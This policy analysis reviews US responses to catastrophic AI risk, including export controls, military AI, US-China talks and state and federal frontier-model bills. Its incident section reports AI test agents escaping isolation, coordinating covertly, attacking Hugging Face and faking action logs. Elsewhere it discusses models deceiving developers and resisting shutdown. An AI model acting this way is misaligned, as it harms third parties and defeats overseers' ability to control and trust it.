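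Limiting China's access to chips can reduce catastrophic risk if it keeps a careless developer from training a dangerous model or gives governments more time to negotiate. It can also increase the risk. A rule that applies only to Chinese companies gives American companies no reason to be careful, and China may develop a chip industry that outsiders can't monitor. The Cairo Review warns that Beijing might act against Taiwan, which makes the most advanced chips, if it thought American companies were close to AGI.

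The terms of a chip restriction help show its purpose. The conditions that Nextgov quotes for H200 sales require the buyer to screen its customers and an independent laboratory to test the chip. They do not require the buyer to test its AI models for dangerous abilities, as a rule designed mainly to prevent a catastrophe probably would. A requirement that chips report their location would serve both competition with China and catastrophe prevention, since it could expose smuggling now and help inspectors verify a treaty later. Only some chip restrictions, then, are evidence of Washington's concern about catastrophe.

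### Four questions about military use

Military AI raises separate questions about how fast the armed forces should adopt it, what weapons may do on their own, who controls nuclear weapons and what conditions suppliers may set. The argument about a race with China applies most directly to the speed of adoption. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, according to Transformer, but the 2024 figure was only about 0.2% of the $842 billion the department requested that year. It understates the total because it excludes AI that the Pentagon buys as part of larger weapons programmes.

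The House's 2027 defence bill would further speed up military adoption of AI through a framework for deploying models rapidly on Pentagon systems (MeriTalk, *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*). The bill would also create a programme to identify, track and fix AI failures and vulnerabilities across the department. People worried about loss of control have wanted such incident reporting for years, though this programme would cover only military systems. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) finds the House generally friendlier to industry than the Senate, whose version has more reporting requirements.

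Autonomous weapons can select and attack targets without further orders from a person. Pentagon policy does not ban them, but it requires designs that let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and senior officials must review some weapons before the department develops or fields them. In November 2026 Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions. He did not define "major" or say how much a human must do. An officer who approved 200 targets in ten minutes, for example, would be involved but would have only three seconds to consider each one. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a vaguer Chinese account, in which Xi asked only that the two countries keep AI "under human control".

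Nuclear command is the narrowest of the four questions and has the most direct connection to mass death. In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government was proposing to hand over that decision, so the pledge required little change, and it has no inspection system. It also does not cover software that interprets radar and satellite data, even though such software could mislead the human who makes the final choice. Even so, the pledge is a rare case of rival governments publicly ruling out one route to an AI catastrophe.

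Several AI companies have loosened their restrictions on military and national security use. OpenAI dropped its ban on military use in January 2024, Meta opened its Llama models to national security agencies that November, and Google lifted its ban on weapons work in February 2025, according to the AI Now Institute. Anthropic kept two restrictions, which led to an open dispute with the Pentagon in February 2026. The company refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted to use them for any lawful purpose. Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

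Soon afterwards, news outlets reported that American forces were using Claude to analyse intelligence and identify targets in the war with Iran. If the reports were right, the armed forces depended on a supplier that their department was trying to drop. The dispute was mainly about whether a company or the government should decide what military AI may do. Neither of Anthropic's restrictions concerned extinction, although a ban on fully autonomous weapons would keep people able to stop a system that went wrong.

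### The US-China dialogue

Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to hold talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva the following May to discuss AI "risk and safety" (White House, 2024). The results were modest, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025). Brookings calls the meeting a mismatch because America sent technical experts, while China's delegation included political and foreign policy officials. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that Beijing wanted to stabilise the whole relationship, whereas Washington saw the talks as a specialised channel for managing risk. More than two years then passed without another official dialogue, according to Xiao's *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026).

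*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that alarm in both capitals over Anthropic's Mythos model led officials to explore an emergency channel before Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. According to the South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026), both governments feared misuse by terrorists and criminal gangs, a threat they can want protection from without trusting each other.

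In September Trump and Xi set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents. Their governments published nearly identical wording, which ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes side by side. The main difference is that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for all AI. Neither passage defines an incident. Trump had said before the summit that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), and said afterwards that America would not be "putting on brakes".

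The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) says that they agreed on minimum guardrails but does not list them. Trump still opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The meeting went ahead even though Commerce had tightened its chip rules three days before. That is some evidence against The Cairo Review's claim that chip policy would prevent any progress on shared safety, but it is weak because the summit produced so few published commitments.

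Security officials seem to pay attention to catastrophic risk when the danger is a terrorist, a foreign government or an accident that both the United States and China fear, and when the remedy lets American developers continue, but to neglect it when the remedy would slow those developers down. Whether the security framing displaced attention to catastrophic risk in 2026 also depends on what would have happened without it. An administration that had shown little interest in AI safety began talking to China because a model looked like a security threat, and it might not have done so otherwise.

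If a swarm of American AI agents broke into a Chinese company, as OpenAI's broke into Hugging Face, Washington could use the new channel to explain that nobody had ordered an attack. That could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding between two nuclear powers. The channel would not require the developer to test its next model more carefully or to wait before training it.

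## What federal and state governments have done about catastrophic risk since 2025

Only American law, not an agreement with Beijing, can require American AI companies to test a model, report an accident or stop a training run. Since January 2025, new requirements of this kind have come from the states, while the federal government has revoked one set of rules, debated another and tried several times to stop the states from imposing their own.

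### Washington's campaign against state AI laws

In January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's executive order, ending its requirement for safety-test reports. He could do this alone because Congress had never written the requirement into law. The Mint opinion piece *The federal government is becoming an agent of AI chaos* cites the revocation as a reason for businesses to distrust rules that rest on executive orders.

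On 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to reject a ten-year ban on state AI laws. The ban would have taken federal funding from states that enforced such laws, according to Butler (2025) in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist*. Senators could have opposed it because they supported chatbot rules, consumer protection or states' rights, so the vote is weak evidence of how many of them feared an AI catastrophe.

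House Republican leaders then tried and failed to put a similar ban into the annual defence bill. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order instead. It directed the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and it cut states with "onerous" AI laws off from part of a federal broadband fund, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). An executive order can't repeal a state law. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, proposed a statement that federal rules already override state AI laws that conflict with them. Its example was Colorado's AI Act, which dealt mainly with discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending.

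A bill in Utah is better evidence of how the administration treats state laws on catastrophic risk. HB 286, by the Republican Doug Fiefia, would have required the largest frontier developers to publish a safety plan and report safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and would have let whistleblowers sue. A Utah House committee approved it without dissent. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the state senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", and the bill died in the senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). The letter may not have been decisive, since state bills die for many reasons, but the administration did oppose a frontier-model bill in a state that its own party runs.

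Congress did keep funding the government's own model testers, giving CAISI up to $10 million in the fiscal 2026 spending package. US agencies value one life at about that much, so the money is well spent if it lowers the chance of everyone in the country dying by one in 340 million. Anyone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% would expect a competent team of testers to reduce the risk by far more than that, and would want to hire more of them. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed writing CAISI into law and authorising $100 million a year for it from fiscal 2027 to 2029, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate bill.

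### What the states require

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if life is in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who report dangers, and the state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

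New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish a safety framework, but it gives them only 72 hours to report an incident. Repeat violations can cost up to $3 million. Illinois passed its law, SB 315, in 2026. Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the federal FRONTIER Act calls the three state laws "closely related" and says the bill's preemption clause targets them.

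California has since added outside checks. Governor Newsom signed SB 813, under which a state agency will designate independent organisations to assess the risks of new frontier models, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors. The deadlines are 1 January 2028 and 1 January 2029 respectively, according to *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026). Neither law requires developers to keep the ability to shut a model down, which SB 1047 would have required.

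SB 53 is binding, but it mainly requires companies to describe their own precautions and report when something goes wrong. A developer could publish a framework that tolerates a 1% chance of catastrophe, follow it exactly and comply with the law. Publishing the framework would still be useful, because journalists, investors and other governments could object to the figure.

### The incidents of 2026 and the responses

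In July 2026, a few months after Anthropic's Mythos model raised alarm about AI hacking, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI had meant about 1,200 agents to work in isolation, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and roughly 700 joined the attack. These figures come from a review by Redwood Research and METR, which study AI risks, as summarised in MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Lawmakers Call for Swift Action on AI Safeguards*. The reviewers also found that agents had successfully faked records of their actions in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, though only on a small scale. OpenAI did not know about the attack for roughly a week, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*. Anthropic and Meta later disclosed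 that their agents had also left test environments and hacked other organisations.

These incidents had many of the features of a focusing event. They were sudden, they happened at more than one company, and the Hugging Face attack had a named victim. But nobody died, and a legislator could reasonably see them as security failures at a few companies rather than early signs of a catastrophe.

| Date in 2026 | Response | Legal effect on developers |
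|---|---|---|
| May | 35 members of Congress sign a letter | None |
| 4 June | Obernolte and Trahan publish the draft Great American AI Act | None |
| 23 July | They introduce the FRONTIER Act | None unless it passes |
| September | Sanders and Casar introduce the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | None unless it passes |
| 15 September | Ten House members ask their leaders for legislation | None |
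| 29 September | Six companies sign a White House accord | Voluntary |
| 19 November | House members launch the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus | None |

The May letter and the June draft came before the attack on Hugging Face, so the attack can't explain them, although the spring's advances in hacking might. It is harder to tell whether the attack influenced the FRONTIER Act. Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* (2026) gives the date of introduction as 23 July, less than two weeks after the attack, but most of the bill's main ideas were already in the longer June draft from which it came. Some accounts date the bill itself to June, but that was the month of the draft.

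The power to halt a model in an emergency may be an exception. It depends on the term "imminent catastrophic risk", which is not among the key terms listed in Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* of the June draft. The sponsors may therefore have added the power between June and July, perhaps because of the attack. This is only a guess, because the list was not meant to be complete.

The responses in September have a clearer link to the incidents. The ten House members called them "warning shots" and noted that committees had already approved dozens of bipartisan AI bills. Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions about the attack. Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating a bipartisan safety bill. LaCasse reported that, according to people familiar with the talks, their main motive was the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned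 that the race to build self-improving models could end in human extinction. If so, his public warning influenced the three senators more than the hack did.

OpenAI also asked Congress that month for mandatory national safety rules, so industry opposition does not fully explain why none passed. But Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Wait for Disaster to Strike'* reports that Republican Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN Congress was "obviously less qualified" to write the rules than the people building the technology. Trump argued that the government already had enough criminal and regulatory authority over AI companies. That authority may be weaker than he suggested, because federal hacking law mostly punishes intentional break-ins, and nobody at OpenAI appears to have told the agents to attack Hugging Face.

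The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act goes furthest. It would bar the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists to protect the public. According to Crowell & Moring, its definition of superintelligence includes the ability to speed up AI research, to enter secured systems without authorisation and to keep running when a human tries to shut it down. The ban might cover no existing system if all of these criteria had to be met, but OpenAI's agents would probably have met the definition in July if one were enough.

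The White House accord covers internal controls at the companies, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, the Associated Press reported. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it, but no court can enforce it. About a month earlier, the White House had described a separate voluntary framework for AI security to a handful of companies without publishing the details, so outsiders can't check whether companies are keeping their promises. More than two dozen advocates asked to see the framework.

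The House caucus is a group of members who share an interest and has no power to pass anything. Seven of its 26 founding members are Republicans (Smalley, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, 2026). Rep. George Whitesides' announcement, *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (2026), presents the caucus as a champion of safety legislation. The caucus also plans to bring in developers, officials and independent experts soon after an AI incident to work out what happened and brief Congress. That could be quite useful because Congress has so few technical staff.

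### How the FRONTIER Act would work

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses almost the same definition of catastrophic risk as California's SB 53, including the threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries. The act sorts developers into three tiers, and those in higher tiers must also meet the requirements of the lower ones.

| Tier | Which companies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
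| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Publish a report on each new model, report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework, hire an outside auditor every year, register with the Commerce Department |
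| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years | Hire a licensed verifier for continuing assessment |

The auditor checks only whether a company did what its framework promised, so a company with a weak framework could pass the audit. The verifier assesses whether the framework and the company's other precautions are good enough. A new under secretary of commerce would license the verifiers and set minimum requirements for the frameworks.

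A verifier would report at least every six months, to the company and the Commerce Department at the same time. The company would then have 14 days to describe how it will fix any problems, and the verifier would have another seven to say whether the fixes are adequate. The department would get the verifier's opinion within 30 days of the original report. If new information showed that an earlier favourable finding no longer held, the verifier would have to report that within seven days. These duties would also cover models that a company uses only internally, which matters because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were in an internal test.

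Under the bill, precautions are good enough if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard could permit a lot of danger. If a model is expected to bring $100 billion in benefits and a life is valued at $10 million, the benefits would outweigh up to 10,000 expected deaths. That is equivalent to about a one in 34,000 chance of killing everyone in the United States, roughly 300 times the limit Huw Price drew from aviation. The bill does not say how to value a life or whose forecast of the benefits to use, so the result would depend heavily on the under secretary's rules and the verifier's judgement.

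The company would also choose and pay its verifier. Before the 2008 financial crisis, bond issuers paid the agencies that rated their bonds, and many of those ratings were far too generous. The bill tries to prevent a repeat by making verifiers prove their independence and by revoking their licences if models they approved turn out to be unsafe. But it also protects them from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless someone can prove wilful misconduct. This protection might attract more firms to the work, though it would also give them less reason to be careful.

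A company that failed to hire a verifier or give it access could face penalties of up to $1 million a day. The bill lists no penalty for failing to meet the safety standard itself, although the under secretary could write rules on when a company must correct a problem.

### Incident reports

A developer would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to the Commerce Department. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would also have to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours. Four kinds of event count:

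- someone steals, changes or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves
- a catastrophic risk causes actual harm
- the developer loses control of a model
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

*Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on an online forum, points out that three of these require no harm. It interprets the loss-of-control clause as covering any model that escapes its test environment. That interpretation is plausible, but companies could dispute it because the bill does not define loss of control.

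The deadline would have done little to speed up a report of the Hugging Face attack. The 72 hours begin when the developer has enough information to reasonably believe an incident has occurred. OpenAI took about a week to find out, so the government could have heard as late as ten days after the attack began. A company that monitored its agents poorly could report an incident later than one that monitored them well. The minimum requirements for frameworks could correct this if they included monitoring.

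### The emergency order

The secretary of commerce could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use on finding that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The process has several steps:

1. The secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order. The company first gets a chance to respond and fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent.
2. The company has ten days to request a hearing, and the secretary has 30 days to decide the case. The government must show that adequate evidence supports the order.
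3. The provisional order expires after 45 days at the latest. To keep the restrictions in place, the secretary must issue a final order before then, with a written finding.
4. The final order lasts 90 days. The secretary can renew it for another 90 days at a time, with a new finding each time.

If the company waited until the tenth day to request a hearing and the secretary took the full 30 days, the department would have five days left to issue a final order. The company could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington. Before then, it could challenge a provisional order there only on constitutional grounds, so it might have to stop work for weeks before any judge considered the evidence. An order would also cover modified versions of the model and new models trained largely on its outputs. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully broke an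 order could go to prison for up to ten years.

The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of serious harm. This definition is a weak point because it leaves unclear whether the harm itself must be close. Under a literal reading, a model could present an imminent risk today even if the harm were years away, which would give the secretary very broad power. If a court instead decided that the harm must be close, the bill might not allow an order until it was too late to help.

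A cyberattack without meaningful human oversight meets the definition only if it could cause at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, not counting a fall in share prices. The attack on Hugging Face probably did much less damage than that, so the secretary would have had to argue that the same agents could soon do something far worse.

Whether the power was used would also depend on who was secretary. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the secretary within 72 hours, but the secretary would not have to act. A secretary who shared Trump's view that the fears about AI are a "hoax" could ignore every warning. The bill makes this procedure the only way for the federal government, including the president, to restrict a model on these grounds. That protects companies from arbitrary orders, but it also means no other federal official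 could step in if the secretary did nothing.

Another limit is that the under secretary could raise the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but not lower it. If better methods let a company train a smaller but equally dangerous model with a tenth of the computing power, the act would not cover that company. Newsom made a similar objection to SB 1047 in 2024.

Even if Congress had passed the bill in December 2026, much of it would have taken effect later, though the emergency power had no such delay. The under secretary would have had 180 days to write the main rules, and large developers would have had a year to publish their frameworks. Very large developers would also have had to hire a verifier within a year after the first available one was licensed. Assessments might therefore not have begun until 2028.

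### The dispute over preemption

The June draft would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models. More than 200 state lawmakers from 42 states opposed the freeze, as did the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions. Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said it turned a minimum standard for state laws into a maximum, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

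The FRONTIER Act narrowed the freeze to fewer subjects but dropped its time limit. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reports. They could still protect children, enforce general laws and regulate how businesses use AI. The preemption therefore applies almost entirely to catastrophic risk, the one subject on which states have few laws and the bill offers a federal replacement. Fiefia, the Utah legislator, objected in December to a three-year freeze because "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). That objection applies even more strongly to the FRONTIER Act's freeze, which has no end date.

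Supporters of preemption reasonably argue that a frontier developer sells the same model everywhere, and that 50 different definitions of an incident would waste effort that could go into safety. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. But Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure rests on the group's own assumptions. About $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, so it is little help in estimating the cost of the frontier-model laws in three states.

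On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised bill that would override weaker state laws but leave stricter ones in force. For example, a federal 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents would probably replace California's 15-day deadline, but a state could still require reports within 24 hours. It would be harder to judge a state law that required stricter audits but allowed slower reports, because someone would have to decide whether to compare whole laws or single clauses. The full text had not been published by the end of November, so nobody outside the negotiations could tell how the bill would handle such cases.

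Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that the new version would also require more incident reporting, and disclosure and audits when companies use AI systems to build better ones with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him.

The revision moves towards what safety groups had asked for. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and other organisations told the Senate that federal rules should set a minimum that states could exceed. They also wanted the government, rather than the companies, to set binding safety standards. The original bill partly did this by setting minimum requirements, but it left each company to write the rest of its framework.

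Losing Obernolte could hurt the revised bill's chances. Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the new House and 56 in the Senate. They could pass the bill in the House without Republican votes, but would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most Senate bills require. If Trump vetoed it, they would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override him. Full preemption might attract those Republicans but could lose Democrats who want to protect their own states' laws.

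### What the incidents changed

The incidents greatly changed what members of Congress said. Legislators who had spoken of AI risks in general could now name an attack, a victim and a company that had failed to notice for a week. The incidents led directly to their letters, hearings and investigations in September, though Coxon's resignation also contributed.

The effect on bills was smaller. The FRONTIER Act began with five co-sponsors and had 11 by mid-November, after the attack, the September warnings and an election. Counting Obernolte, 12 of the 435 House members backed it. The bill to ban superintelligence came after the incidents and might not have existed without them, but its main sponsor, Bernie Sanders, was already worried about advanced AI.

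There is little sign of any effect on votes. The House Science Committee approved 11 bills from the Great American AI package in July, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). These bills were mostly about research, education and the workforce. The FRONTIER Act went to a different committee, Energy and Commerce, and was pending there in September (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December, but Trahan was still rewriting the text on 1 December.

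Congress appears to have passed no law by early December 2026 requiring frontier developers to guard against catastrophic risk. On 2 December Keith described states as acting "in the absence of comprehensive federal legislation". That description does not rule out a narrower provision in a larger law, and the defence bill for 2027 was still unfinished. But none of the main proposals on frontier models had become law, and the accord and the administration's security framework were both voluntary.

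California imposed new duties after the incidents through SB 813 and AB 1405. The legislature had been considering both bills since 2025, so the incidents may have helped them pass but were not the reason they were introduced.

The election explains some of what happened in November better than the incidents do. Trahan published her outline and the caucus launched on the same day, 16 days after Democrats won the House. The attack on Hugging Face gave Trahan no particular reason to protect state laws, but a Democratic majority made it possible to pass a bill on terms that Obernolte disliked. The caucus cited the incidents in its announcement, though the election may also have influenced its members.

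Anger over data centres probably made AI a more urgent subject throughout Congress, and the exit poll can't separate the two concerns. But that anger doesn't explain what the safety proposals contain. None of the FRONTIER Act's duties concern electricity, water or land, and a legislator who wanted to satisfy voters angry about those could support the permitting law instead.

That law also suggests that lack of time was not the main obstacle. Senate negotiators published their compromise on 30 September, and the bill reached the president about nine weeks later despite more than 170 proposed amendments, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Congress Passes Landmark Permitting Reform Bill* (2026). But the negotiators had worked on it throughout the two-year Congress, and Trump strongly supported it. The FRONTIER Act was only a few months old, its sponsors disagreed about preemption, and the president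 saw no need for new rules. If the act does not pass before the current Congress ends in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

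## Whether attention to one AI risk reduces attention to another

Congress passed the permitting law but not the FRONTIER Act. Someone who fears extinction from AI could see this as another AI issue displacing theirs. Conversely, critics of extinction warnings have complained since 2023 that the warnings draw attention away from other AI issues.

### The charge that extinction talk takes time and money

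The claim that catastrophic AI risk distracts from present harms is more convincing about institutions than about people's feelings. Legislators and funders have limited time and money, and they depend on experts to tell them which problems matter. If well-funded groups supply experts who talk about extinction, legislators will spend hearings on systems that do not exist yet and delay laws against documented harms.

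Bender and Hanna (2023) made this charge against Congress in *Congressional 'AI' Hearings Say More about Lawmakers*, an episode of their podcast, complaining of an alarmist fixation on "p(doom)", a person's estimate of the probability that AI destroys humanity, when laws on data privacy were overdue. According to Swoboda and colleagues, the *Nature* editorial that Huw Price disputes also argued that talk of doomsday lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion of regulation. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues call the result a "visibility gap" around social, political, economic and environmental harms, according to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026).

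In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) apply the argument to funding. They cite $336 million that Open Philanthropy directed to AI safety research, and the fellow in Senator Martin Heinrich's office. They also object to longtermist reasoning because it prioritises preventing extinction however many people AI harms today. They say that work on near and distant risks could be mutually helpful in theory, but not when "one framework is designed to override the other".

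That objection is fair when applied to a longtermist funder, but the Senate roadmap that Heinrich helped write shows little sign of longtermist reasoning. Open Philanthropy's $336 million is not evidence that researchers on bias or privacy lost funding. They lost it only if Open Philanthropy would otherwise have given them the money, and a foundation interested in global catastrophes might well have spent it on pandemics instead.

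### The reverse claim

People who fear extinction can likewise argue that other AI issues draw attention away from it. A member of Congress whose voters are angry about AI can support a bill on electricity costs, tell them she has acted on AI, and face less pressure to do anything else. Competition with China can also take up a hearing that might have dealt with loss of control. *Congress Asks Better Questions*, by the blogger thezvi, describes a House hearing called "Authoritarians and Algorithms: Why U.S. AI Must Lead" in which most of the talk was about winning, though some members asked excellent questions about much more advanced AI.

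But Congress might hear little from voters about extinction even if data centres and other AI issues weren't competing for attention. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) conclude that messages about existential risk have not produced sustained public mobilisation. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and see no connection between extinction and their own lives.

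People worried about present harms and people worried about catastrophe may also be wrong to blame each other for the lack of attention to their concerns. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analysed 15 hours of testimony from six Senate hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024. She found that present harms lost out to the belief that nobody can stop AI, the idea that American companies must lead, and promises of future benefits such as cures for cancer. Fear of catastrophe lost out to the same beliefs. Senator Richard Blumenthal thought superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away, yet said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen". Leach sorted statements into themes and did not measure the time spent on each risk, so her study can't show how much time either concern lost.

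### The premises of the distraction argument

Swoboda and colleagues set out the distraction argument formally. Its first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects, and its second is that those effects distract from present harms.

| Premise | What Swoboda and colleagues found |
|---|---|
| Talk of existential risk increases hype and investment | Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation |
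| Executives dominate policy discussions and ask to regulate themselves | Executives are prominent, but so were those in tobacco and energy, who usually played risks down |
| Companies steer public discussion towards future risks | Little evidence; Google, for example, publicly withdrew an image generator over biased and inaccurate pictures |
| Political leaders concentrate on future AI when they propose laws | Evidence points the other way, such as California's laws on deepfakes |
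| These effects distract from present harms | Possible, but attention is not always zero-sum |

None of the premises is well supported, though Swoboda and colleagues accept that some trade-offs between kinds of risk are likely. Their version of the argument is harder to defend than necessary because it requires all four effects, when one effect that is real and causes distraction would be enough to make the critic's case.

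The fourth effect matters most for legislatures. California legislators spent months on SB 1047, a bill on frontier models. Swoboda and colleagues point out that Governor Newsom vetoed it, but the legislators had already spent that time. The bills on deepfakes that the same legislature passed that year support their position better, because they show that its work on catastrophic risk did not prevent those laws. That work could still have delayed some other bill without anyone noticing.

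Risto Uuk, one of the paper's authors, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence. His affiliation is no reason to dismiss the analysis, because anyone can check its steps. However, the paper takes much of its evidence from a single review of events in 2023.

### Grunewald's review

That review, by Grunewald, looked for signs that present harms received less attention after warnings about extinction became prominent in spring 2023. Grunewald works on AI governance and disclosed being closer to the people who worry about existential risk.

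On policy, Grunewald noted that Biden's executive order dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as dangerous models, and that members of Congress introduced bipartisan bills on workers' rights, deepfakes and elections in the second half of the year. Grunewald did accept the British government's AI Safety Summit as weak evidence of crowding out, because three of its four roundtables on risk concerned subjects related to existential risk. These examples show that present harms stayed on the agenda, but not how much more officials would have done about them if nobody had mentioned extinction.

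Google searches for most critics of AI companies, and for most organisations working on present harms, held steady or rose. Grunewald also estimated how searches for existential risk affected searches for other subjects, after allowing for general interest in AI. Most effects, including the one for autonomous weapons, were too small to distinguish from zero. Grunewald identified copyright as the only present harm that may have lost attention, with searches falling by 0.3 standard deviations for each standard deviation of extra interest in existential risk. But the published table also shows a small fall for "AI ethics", with a confidence interval that excludes zero. The estimates assume that nothing else drove both kinds of search, an assumption Grunewald conceded was false.

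Prominent critics gained Twitter followers faster during and after the wave of warnings about extinction. This may be because journalists wanted someone to answer the warnings, in which case the warnings gave the critics an audience. However, follower counts are a poor measure of influence in Congress.

Funding bears more directly on the critics' charge. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. In November 2023 ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms. Grants take months to arrange, so some of these decisions may have predated the warnings. The November promise also can't be compared with Open Philanthropy's $336 million, because neither sum has a stated spending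 period.

Grunewald's last comparison was with environmentalism, where campaigners rarely accuse people who fear climate collapse of distracting from present pollution. Grunewald drew little from this comparison, because the reason may be that most environmentalists worry about both.

### Three experiments with headlines

Experiments can isolate the effect of extinction warnings, at least for individuals, whereas historical records can't separate it from everything else that happened in 2023. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total between February and June 2024, registering their hypotheses in advance. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

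Hoes and Gilardi divided the participants into four groups. One read five headlines, each with a short lead text, about AI as an existential threat. Another read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years and how significant they would be.

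The table gives the effects of the existential headlines. The adjusted p-value is the probability of seeing an effect at least that large if the headlines did nothing, corrected for the number of hypotheses tested. Researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as statistically significant.

| Rating | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | Under 0.01 |
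| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Under 0.01 |
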